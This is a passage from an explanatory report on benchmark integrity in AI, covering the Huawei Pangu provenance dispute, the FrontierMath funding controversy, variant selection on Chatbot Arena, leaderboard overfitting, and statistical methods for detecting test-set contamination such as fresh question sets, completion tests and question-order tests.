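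Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recall in *modelDNA* that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. They say people argued for days over the figure of 0.927, until someone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models. Their tool compares a model with 37 possible ancestors after about two minutes of downloading. They consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so it reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's.

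#### Huawei's denial

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu Pro MoE, responded on July 5 that it had trained the model from scratch on Ascend hardware and had not continued training another company's model. The analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

HonestAGI had also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. The lab said that some basic components drew on open-source code and that it had "clearly marked" the copyright, according to the statement quoted in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025). Code is the instructions for running a model, while the weights are what the model has learned. A company can borrow the code, credit it properly and still train its own weights, so the notice is weak evidence of copying.

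Huawei's denial of continued training is harder to assess because it rests on the company's word. Training logs or early saved copies of the model could have settled the question.

#### The letter

A day later, a Chinese forum reposted *盘古之殇* (2025, roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu"), a long anonymous letter first published on GitHub. The writer claimed to belong to the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab and accused another group in the lab of repackaging outside models three times.

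By the writer's account, the first occasion came when Pangu was falling behind its competitors, a 230-billion-parameter model had failed in training, and pressure from managers was growing. The other group then presented a 135-billion-parameter model that scored about ten points higher on average. The group said it had adapted Huawei's older model of that size. The writer says an internal analysis found that the new model was Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B with extra layers and further training. The old Huawei model had 107 layers and the new one had 82, and part of the code was still named after Qwen.

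The second was Pangu Pro MoE, which the writer, like HonestAGI, traced to Qwen2.5-14B. Colleagues had told the writer that the group trained it on dirty data to remove signs of its origin. The third was a model with 718 billion parameters, which the group allegedly built on DeepSeek V3 and loaded from a folder still called "deepseekv3".

According to the letter, team members wanted to report the first case internally, but managers stopped them. The writer claims that more senior managers later learned of the case and did nothing, because good results from a repackaged model also helped them.

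The writer had an obvious grievance. The letter says the accused group took other people's data, code and credit, and it praises a model by the writer's own team as honestly trained from scratch. Resentment makes exaggeration more likely, especially about motives, but it doesn't make the claims false, since people who lose out to cheating have good reason to be angry. The writer also admitted that some of the account came from colleagues, and withheld internal records for fear that Huawei would trace them.

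Huawei issued its denial before the letter appeared on the forum, so the denial didn't address the claims about the other two models. In March 2026 Wang Yunhe, whom the writer had named as head of the accused group, left Huawei after nearly nine years. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* relays a report that he had founded a start-up. Senior researchers often leave large companies for start-ups, so his departure is almost no evidence about whether the letter's claims are true.

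The evidence that Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Qwen is fairly strong, mainly because of the measurements. The claim that managers knew and tolerated this depends on one unidentified person's account.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Its problems were new and unpublished, which readers took to mean that AI companies couldn't prepare for them. On December 20, OpenAI promoted its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of slightly over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" in a new version of the FrontierMath paper released the same day. Epoch hadn't mentioned OpenAI in the four previous versions.

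In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch wrote in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. But it had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or use common online editing tools, in case the questions leaked. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder.

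The contractor had heard only "second-hand" that OpenAI had the problems and answers, and guessed from the timing of the acknowledgement that Epoch had agreed not to disclose the funding. They said they knew of no agreement that barred OpenAI from training on the problems, and had slight evidence that none existed.

Epoch confirmed most of this. Tamay Besiroglu, replying for Epoch under the post, wrote that its contract had prevented it from disclosing who paid for the benchmark or that OpenAI could see much of it. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. He also said there was "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the material for training.

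Epoch AI said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch could test any model on the problems but could not show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch had asked to reveal OpenAI's role before the November announcement, but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch.

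Besiroglu first said the held-out set allowed Epoch to check models independently, but Epoch later clarified that the set was still being finalised. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the organisation hadn't yet verified the 25% score. He personally believed the score was legitimate and that OpenAI hadn't trained on the problems.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But several people who commented on the post pointed out that the promise covered only training. A team with the problems and solutions could still test a model on them repeatedly and keep the changes that raised its score, which other companies could not do because they had never seen the problems.

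Commenters disagreed about whether a written promise would have been better. One of the mathematicians doubted it and asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept its promise. Another commenter replied that a binding agreement would put the company at greater legal risk if a whistleblower exposed a breach. That seems right, although enforcing it would still depend on someone inside the company noticing the breach and being willing to report it.

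Epoch misled its contributors, and readers of the o3 announcement should have been told that OpenAI owned the test. But the score may still have been accurate, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they argue that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

### A report from 2026

In 2026, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* summarised a report by The Information that xAI had spent months training its coding models on Claude's answers. After Anthropic cut off official access in January, engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service. Musk had already admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called this standard in the industry.

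Like the Pangu dispute, this concerns a model's origin, but it could still affect how people read a leaderboard. If a model learned to write code by imitating Claude and then beat Claude in a public vote, part of its rank would reflect Anthropic's work. Musk's admission is strong evidence about OpenAI's models because he spoke in court against his own company's interest, but it doesn't confirm the report about Claude.

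### How to weigh an insider's account

To judge these cases, it helps to ask who is speaking, how they know, whether they have documents, how specific their claims are, and whether anyone else can check them.

| Case | Identity | Direct knowledge | Specificity | Documents | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 post | Anonymous | Possible, if the writer worked there | Low: no benchmark named | None with the post | Very little without the training data |
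| LeCun on Llama 4 | Named | Probably from colleagues | Low | None cited | The Arena version only |
| xAI instructions | Unnamed sources | Not needed if the documents are genuine | Names the leaderboard and a rival | Yes | Whether the documents are genuine |
| Pangu letter | Anonymous | Partly | High: models, layer counts, file names | Withheld | Pangu Pro MoE's public weights |
| FrontierMath post | Epoch contractor | Partly, and the writer said which parts | High | Successive versions of Epoch's paper | Epoch confirmed the main points |

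The FrontierMath post turned out to be the most reliable. The contractor separated what they had seen from what they had heard, and pointed to public documents. Epoch also answered the post. If it had refused, readers would have known about OpenAI's "support" but could only have guessed about the company's access to the problems.

Although LeCun is one of the best-known scientists in the field, his account has fewer details than the anonymous Pangu letter. His name makes it unlikely that he invented the story, but we still don't know which benchmarks he meant.

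Specific details can also mislead. To prove that they worked at Huawei, the Pangu writer described an office move, compulsory Saturdays and an afternoon tea at which the staff got crayfish. An outsider would have had trouble inventing these details, so they are decent evidence that the writer was an employee. But hundreds of people could have known them without knowing anything about Qwen. The claims about the 82 layers and the folder name matter more, because Huawei could check them and disprove them if they were false.

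#### How far a single post should change your mind

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a company trained on a test set. You then read an anonymous post accusing it of doing so, and you judge that such a post is three times as likely to appear if the charge is true as if it is false.

Suppose 10 of 100 companies in this position are guilty, and such a post appears for 30% of the guilty companies and 10% of the innocent ones. There will then be 3 true posts and 9 false ones. A post therefore raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 25%, but the charge is still probably false.

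These numbers are only illustrative. The factor of three matters most, and it depends on how easily a false post could come about. After a disappointing launch, when many people are annoyed and a hoax would get a lot of attention, the factor may be close to one. It would be higher for a post full of details that the company could easily disprove.

A second post would raise the estimate from 25% to 50% if it were equally informative and its writer knew nothing of the first, but a post that repeated the first would add nothing. In the Huawei case, the letter's author had read HonestAGI's analysis, so their agreement about Qwen2.5-14B is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. The claims about Qwen 1.5 110B and DeepSeek V3 could not have come from that analysis, but they have less outside support.

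#### What anonymity costs

Anonymity protects sources because their employer doesn't know whom to dismiss or sue. The Pangu writer mentioned having a family and being afraid of losing their job, and promised to post daily messages to show that they were safe. But because the writer is anonymous, nobody can ask them a follow-up question, confirm what job they did or find out whether they have lied before.

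An internal record would have been the most convincing evidence the Pangu writer could have published, but also the most likely to identify them. A journalist can reduce that risk by checking a source's identity and documents without publishing the source's name. Readers then have to trust the journalist, but a news outlet can lose its reputation if it gets the story wrong.

#### Why these cases can't show how common cheating is

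A handful of published cases can't show how common misconduct is, because the same number could appear whether a few teams misbehaved or hundreds did and almost everyone kept quiet. Branford and Kraft say that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, and perhaps impossible, to prove.

The Pangu letter contains a little evidence that people do keep quiet. The writer recalls asking departing colleagues whether they would expose what had happened. One said no, because it would waste time and might make life worse for those who stayed. But some published accusations are probably false, and teams that report their scores correctly rarely make the news for it.

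The cases that come to light are also unusual. Llama 4 attracted suspicion because it disappointed people. A model that had been tuned to benchmarks but also performed well might have attracted none. HonestAGI could make its comparison only because Huawei had published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE.

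## What leaderboard records reveal about picking the best variant

Outsiders could look for variant selection on Chatbot Arena because anyone can talk to the site's anonymous models and count them. Researchers did this for three months in early 2025 and published the results that April in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

### Counting the hidden models

Most of the researchers, including the first author, Shivalika Singh, worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They contacted the organisers in November 2024 after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles (head-to-head votes) than its proprietary rivals. In those discussions, they learned that some companies were privately testing several versions. They therefore had a commercial grievance, which they disclosed in the paper.

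The paper draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from LMArena, which had apparently removed the private models before sharing it. To find them, the researchers wrote a script that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. It asked the models "Who are you?" and then a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model names itself, so the script shouldn't have affected the ranking.

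A model code-named "kronus" answered 73 times that it was Llama and that Meta had trained it. The researchers used such answers to attribute 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They couldn't identify 14 others.

A model's answer about its own identity is imperfect evidence. Several private models answered that they were ChatGPT, but the researchers attributed them to LMArena, which was running its own experiment. The researchers attributed seven of Meta's 27 models on the basis of four answers or fewer, and another company could have built a model on Llama's public weights. The other 20 each gave at least eight answers identifying themselves as Meta's. LMArena knew the true number, and in its rebuttal it disputed many of the paper's figures but not this one. So 27 is probably about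 right, though it may be too low, since the script could record only the models it encountered.

The dates are less certain. The paper says Meta tested all 27 variants in March 2025, but its tables show two of them in battles in February.

### Who gets the votes and the prompts

LMArena decides how often each model appears. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each took part in about 34% of the battles the researchers sampled, while no model from the small developer Reka exceeded 3.3%. These are peaks from daily samples of 100 to 200 battles, so they probably exaggerate the usual difference, but chance can't explain a tenfold gap. OpenAI's peak also came the day after it released GPT-4.5, when LMArena needed votes on the new model.

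Each battle also gives the developer data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena users send to the model, but a developer whose model runs elsewhere could ask LMArena for only 20% of the data on that model. The researchers estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Private variants add to a company's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

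Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much this data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters three times, changing only the share of training data that came from the Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). They gave each version the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a test that LMArena built from its users' requests, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the 30% version 42.7% and the 70% version 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not improve their general knowledge.

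The researchers call this overfitting, which is a little harsh. Unless some of the 500 prompts were also in the training data, the model did get better at the kinds of requests Arena users make. But by training on tasks that resemble the test, a company with plenty of Arena data can climb the ranking without making its model better at much else.

### LMArena's rebuttal

LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This reply disappointed Willison, because a company could still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and quietly withdraw the rest.

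A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, addressed the paper's claims one at a time. LMArena, now called Arena, was right about several of them.

It objected to a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because 8.8% covers only fully open-source models and leaves out open-weight ones such as Llama. The current version of the paper lists open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.5%.

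LMArena also denied having an "unstated policy" that favoured some companies. It had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted them that April. But in the passage he quoted, LMArena said only that companies could test unreleased models anonymously. In its rebuttal, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that companies could test several variants, so it apparently hadn't done so before.

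LMArena said that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that larger companies submitted more because they developed more. It added that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January, two or three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. That example is weaker than it sounds, because Cohere says it had never tested privately before and entered its variants to study the practice. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, which may not have known they could ask or may have had nothing to test in those months.

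The two sides mostly agreed on the facts about sampling. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, regardless of who makes them, to give users a better experience.

The best-known number in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was a 112% gain from training on Arena data, a rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard. LMArena objected that ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, doesn't represent votes by people. The researchers had pointed out that rankings on ArenaHard and the Arena correlate at 98.6%, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained towards the test. In the abstract for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the researchers now specify that the gain was on ArenaHard. They also refer to "one provider" with 27 variants, where the earlier abstract named Meta.

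Cohere had also entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores weren't meaningfully different. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that enters one model twice can publish the higher score.

The widest disagreement was over how much a company gains by choosing among its variants. A simulation in the paper suggested that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points. LMArena's simulation gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The estimates differ so much mainly because LMArena measured only luck, while the paper also counted real differences between the variants.

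### How much luck adds

Suppose a company enters N equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score. Each version's score is its true rating plus a random error, because only a limited number of people vote on it. The errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation s, so about two thirds of the scores fall within s points of the true rating.

A short calculation shows how much luck is likely to have added to that score. If one error has a probability p of falling below a certain level, the probability that all ten do is p¹⁰. The largest of the ten errors has an even chance of exceeding that level when p¹⁰ = 0.5, so p is about 0.933. On a normal curve, 93.3% of errors fall below 1.5s. For 27 versions, p is about 0.975 and the level is about 1.95s. The average largest error is slightly above this midpoint, because the largest error is occasionally very large.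 The average is about 1.5s for 10 versions and 2.0s for 27.

With s = 10 rating points, a model whose true rating is 1400 would on average get a published score of about 1415 as the best of 10 variants, or 1420 as the best of 27. A 20-point lead is small, since it means winning about 53% of the votes against the lower-rated model, but it can move a model up several places where many models have similar scores.

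An s of 10 is realistic. By the formula in the paper's appendix, s is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives 10 points after roughly 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. At 3,000 votes, luck would be worth about 13 points to the best of 27 versions and 14 to the best of 50. This is close to LMArena's 11. (The appendix gets 17.7 for 50 versions, but its formula gives an upper limit, not the average.)

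LMArena argues that this bias fades quickly as new users vote on the released model, but it fades more slowly if the old votes stay in the score. If a model is picked based on 3,000 votes and then collects 2,000 new ones, three fifths of its lucky advantage remains, so a 13-point advantage shrinks to about 8. If the leaderboard drops the old votes, the advantage disappears. In either case, the company may already have used the first score in its launch announcement.

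### When the variants really differ

Companies don't usually enter 27 copies of the same model. They change the training data or the style of the answers, and some versions turn out better than others. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, LMArena complained that the researchers had mixed these real differences with luck, and that their result depended entirely on how widely they chose to spread the variants' ratings. The researchers' paper is also inconsistent about the result, because its appendix puts the gain at 50 points for 20 variants.

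Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random error still has a standard deviation of 10. The scores will then have a standard deviation of about 22 (the square root of 20² + 10²), and the best score will be about 45 points above the average variant's true rating. On average, about 36 of those points will be real improvement and about 9 will be luck, because true differences account for four fifths of the variance (400 of 500).

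Most of the gain in this example is a real improvement in what voters prefer. LMArena considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's job. Arena now tells its users that AI companies test many variations anyway, so the site lets the public influence which ones go forward. That is a reasonable defence if the company releases the winner, which Meta didn't do with Maverick. The released version's fall in the ranking was probably much too large to be explained by luck in picking the best of 27 variants, which suggests a real difference between the two versions.

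Other developers still have reason to complain. In another of the paper's simulations, a company that made many attempts outranked a competitor whose models were better on average, because the competitor had made only one attempt.

### The rules in 2026

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and stop companies from withdrawing them. It proposed a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each company. It also recommended that LMArena sample models more fairly, retire open and proprietary models at the same rate, and publish a full list of retired models. LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the paper counted 205 that hardly appeared in battles any more. Leaving models out of battles can distort the rankings, because users' questions change and a model that has stopped competing keeps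 a rating based on old questions.

LMArena (2025) agreed to the list, promising in its rules of May 27 to record retired models publicly from June 15. It also said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

The current rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apply a similar label more widely. A score is now "preliminary" after any anonymous testing, however few variants the company tried, until the released model has enough fresh votes. The rules don't specify a number. A company that wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the company releases a different one.

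Arena hasn't adopted the paper's two main proposals. Companies can still test several variants with no fixed limit, "subject to our system's constraints", and can withdraw a variant before its rating is stable. Arena gives companies the results privately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version of the rules dated April 30, contains the same provisions.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models and changes in method. In July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from July 1 onwards. But the entries for that summer and autumn don't include the number of private variants that came before each model, so someone reading a launch announcement still can't tell whether to subtract 15 points for luck, 20 points, or none.

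### How scores leak the answers

A score can also rise misleadingly when a team submits one version after another to the same secret test. This can happen even if nobody sees the questions, because the team learns a little about the answers from each score.

A person who answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random will get about 500 right, sometimes a few more and sometimes a few fewer. If they submit 400 such answer sheets, reverse every answer on those that scored below 500, and combine all 400 by majority vote, the combined sheet should get about 69% right. With 100 sheets, it would get about 60%. After the reversals, the sheets average slightly more than 50% right, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The person hasn't read any of the questions and would still get about 50% on a new test.

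Blum and Hardt (2015) found in *The Ladder* that the possible error on an ordinary contest leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions can double it. They proposed a leaderboard that shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so that teams learn nothing from small lucky changes. With k submissions and n test questions, the error on this leaderboard is at most on the order of the cube root of log(k)/n, which grows very slowly as submissions increase.

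*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that this protection would need about a million test questions to keep the error to one percentage point. A team could also defeat the protection by opening a new account for every submission.

Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they examined the entries to a real contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Their formula describes the worst case, and teams that aren't trying to exploit a leaderboard may overfit much less.

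The ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles with coloured grids, shows how many scores can accumulate on one test. Its organisers and their predecessors used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. The true number may be higher, since *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) counts 17,789 entries in that year's contest alone, though some may not have produced a score.

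In 2024 the contestants' programs ran on a machine without internet access, so the puzzles could not leak directly, but scores could still give clues about them. If a team added a routine for mirror images and its score rose from 40 to 43, it could guess that about three of the hidden puzzles involved reflections and work harder on those. *ARC-AGI-2* warns of a "substantial risk" that entries became tuned to those 100 puzzles, though it doesn't measure the effect. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers have since switched to two sets of 120 puzzles, one for scores during the contest and the other for the final result.

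The same leakage can occur when an AI company's managers merely ask for a higher score on a public benchmark, which isn't improper, and its engineers keep the changes that raise it. An employee who sees the score rise while the model gets no better in use might reasonably but wrongly suspect that someone had trained on the test set.

### What Arena's private records could settle

The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta had gained by choosing among them. Arena presumably could, because its records should show when Meta entered each version, how people voted on it, and whether Meta withdrew it early. Arena could estimate how much of the experimental Maverick's 1417 rating was luck by comparing that rating with the other variants' ratings and with the same model's results from later voters.

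Those records wouldn't show why there were 27 versions. Meta might have been looking for the highest score it could advertise, comparing models of different sizes, or trying out several personalities before choosing one. The records also wouldn't show what data each version was trained on or what managers had told the engineers. In xAI's case, the public learned about the instructions to contractors from leaked documents, not from WebDev Arena's results.

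Arena's records could confirm only part of LeCun's account, because they cover only one leaderboard. Checking whether Meta used other versions for its mathematics or coding scores would require Meta's own logs of which model it ran on each test.

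## What outsiders can learn by testing the model

Testing a finished model can sometimes give outsiders clues about its training data, which leaderboard records don't contain. They can check whether the model does worse on new questions than on public ones of the same difficulty, or look for signs that it has memorized the public ones. If the model has open weights, they can do both without the company's help.

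### New questions of equal difficulty

A lower score on new questions is weak evidence of benchmark tuning if those questions are harder than the old ones, so testers spend most of their effort matching the difficulty.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examined how far models had overfitted to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that had been public since 2021. The researchers, who worked for Scale AI, had annotators write 2,108 new problems without help from a language model. The annotators followed a target number of arithmetic steps so that the mix of short and long problems matched GSM8K's. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. After a further audit, they removed more problems until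 the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with big numbers. They called the remaining 1,205 problems GSM1k.

They then had people compare the new problems with the old ones. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

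Some models nevertheless did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points. Scores fell for nearly all Phi and Mistral models, but little or not at all for GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The models that did worse could still reason. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' good results. Their developers might have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models might have been strong enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers leaned towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a developer could train a model on an entire test set without producing a gap, as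 long as the questions were easy for that model.

A new test also stays new only until it is published. The researchers kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, so models developed since then may have been trained on it as well.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 old questions correctly and 85% of 1,000 new ones. Both scores would have been a little different with another 1,000 questions of the same kind. The standard error measures this uncertainty. For a proportion p of correct answers to n questions, it is √(p(1−p)/n), which gives 0.95 points for the old questions and 1.13 for the new ones. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.47 points. The gap of 5 points is therefore about 3.4 standard errors, and a gap that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about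 once in 1,400 comparisons.

Suppose each set has only 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The standard error of the difference rises to 3.3 points, so the same gap is only 1.5 standard errors. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence. A tester would need about 350 questions in each set for a 5-point gap to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors, and about 2,000 for a 2-point gap. Experts who can write graduate-level science questions are expensive.

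Running the same questions again addresses only part of the uncertainty in a model's score. Lambert reports that scores from repeated runs of the same model on GPQA had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but the set has only 198 questions, and the model might have scored higher or lower on a different 198.

GSM1k was large enough to detect a drop of 8 points. At scores around 75%, the difference between a model's results on GSM8K and GSM1k has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a drop that size is very unlikely to be luck. By the same formula, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's drop of about 16 points on 89 altered programming tasks is about 2.5 standard errors. This probably understates the evidence, because the formula doesn't account for the pairing of each altered task with its original, and a paired comparison is more precise.

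A tester who compares many models on many benchmarks will find some large gaps by chance. In 100 comparisons of models that were not tuned to the benchmarks, about five gaps will exceed two standard errors. It would be wrong to publish those five as discoveries and leave out the other 95.

A tester can't work out from the arithmetic whether the new questions are harder. If they are, a larger sample will only make the tester more confident of the wrong conclusion. Giving both sets to several models can help. If they all score about 5 points lower on the new set, it is probably harder, but if one scores 10 points lower and the rest only 2, that model is worth investigating further.

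### When the new test is a different kind of test

Liang and colleagues wanted a private test that they could replace every six months. They generate multiple-choice questions from recent scientific articles, in which the model must put shuffled sentences back in order, fill in missing ones, or choose the passage that comes next. They measure the gap between public and private scores with a "rugged score", which for a matched pair of tests is the difference between the two scores divided by their average.

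No model could have seen the questions, but putting sentences in order is a different skill from answering an exam question about economics. Suppose a model that wasn't tuned to a public benchmark gets 70% on it and can only guess at the order of the sentences. With four options it will get about 25%, which gives it a rugged score of about 0.95. That is in the middle of the published range, 0.48 to 1.41.

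Some of the private results are also too low to reflect ability. Phi-4-Reasoning got between 1% and 4% on the ordering task, far below what guessing would get, and Qwen3-14B got about 5% while the smaller Qwen3-8B got about 30%. The researchers had limited every answer to 50 tokens, and a model trained to reason at length may not reach its answer within that limit. Phi-3-mini, which had one of the highest rugged scores, also got only about 5% on the ordering task. A model can apparently look tuned to the benchmark by this measure because it failed to answer in the expected form.

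### A gap without test questions in the training data

Even an accurately measured gap on closely matched questions doesn't prove contamination. Zhang and colleagues looked for a link between the two by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36.

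The exceptions are more informative. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, although it didn't assign especially high probability to the test questions. Its developers had trained it with rewards for individual steps of reasoning, and the researchers suspect that these rewards passed on information about GSM8K's solutions but not the questions themselves. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they assigned very high probability to the test questions and their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the published training data.

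So a model can overfit without having been trained on the test, and training on a small part of the test doesn't always cause overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first could happen if a developer collects training data that resembles the benchmark, or saves many versions of a model during training and keeps the one that scores best. The former is training on similar tasks, which is widely accepted, and the latter is a form of hill-climbing. Testing a model on fresh questions can't distinguish either practice from training on the test set, and that distinction matters most when someone accuses a company of cheating.

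### Asking a model to finish the question

The second family of tests checks directly whether models have memorized test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

One benchmark problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given that opening, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B instead made up a question about divisors. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of problems exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama. It also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of problems when given only the first 60% of each.

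Outsiders can run this test on any model that will continue a piece of text, without access to the training data or the model's probabilities. A chat service may not allow this if it treats every input as a message. The test has no built-in rate of false alarms, so testers have to estimate one from questions that the model can't have seen.

Wu and colleagues tested both models on LiveMathBench, a set of problems released in May 2025, and neither completed any of the questions exactly. The AIME, a yearly American mathematics contest with 30 problems, provides a better comparison because its style hardly changes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025.

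The test becomes less reliable as the model gets more of each question. When given the first 80% of the text, Llama 3.1 8B completed three of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, although Meta had released the model in 2024, before the exam took place. The endings of some problems are easy to guess. Without a comparison to problems newer than the model, a tester might mistake such completions for memorization.

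There is very strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500, but only weak evidence that anyone intended this. Wu and colleagues point to public code repositories that contain benchmark problems with their solutions, and think Alibaba probably picked these up when it collected pre-training data from the web.

They also found a sign of memorization when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards instead of rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose, while Llama's did not. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved reliably only when the researchers rewarded correct answers. They attribute the MATH-500 gain to random rewards strengthening the outputs the model was already most likely to produce, which included memorized answers.

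Lambert's view that only contamination can explain gains of this sort may be too strong. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to an unfamiliar prompt format, and long sums differ in kind from competition problems. The completion test is simpler and more convincing.

### The order of the questions

In most benchmarks, the order of the questions is arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. But if the file appeared many times in the training data, the model may have learned which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test.

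The tester might split 1,000 questions into 50 blocks of 20. For each block, the tester feeds the questions to the model in their published order and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the words. The tester then does the same for about 50 shuffled versions of the block and subtracts the average of those totals from the total for the published order. If the model was not trained on the file, the 50 differences should average about zero. Suppose they average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1/√50, or 0.14, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would produce an average that high about once in 300 tests.

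The main advantage of this method is that the tester can choose the rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, the test will wrongly flag about 5% of clean cases, provided that the order of the questions is arbitrary. The tester needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a text. Anyone can calculate them from open weights, but a company that sells access to a model may not reveal them.

To find out how much the test would miss, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test easily caught all seven sets inserted ten times or more but missed all three inserted once. In further trials, it became reliable at about four copies. The researchers note that a single copy barely raises a model's score, so some of these misses may not matter much.

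They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found only one clearly suspicious result, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. They reported 38 results, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 4% of the time, so they were sensible not to call it proof.

#### False alarms from files with a natural order

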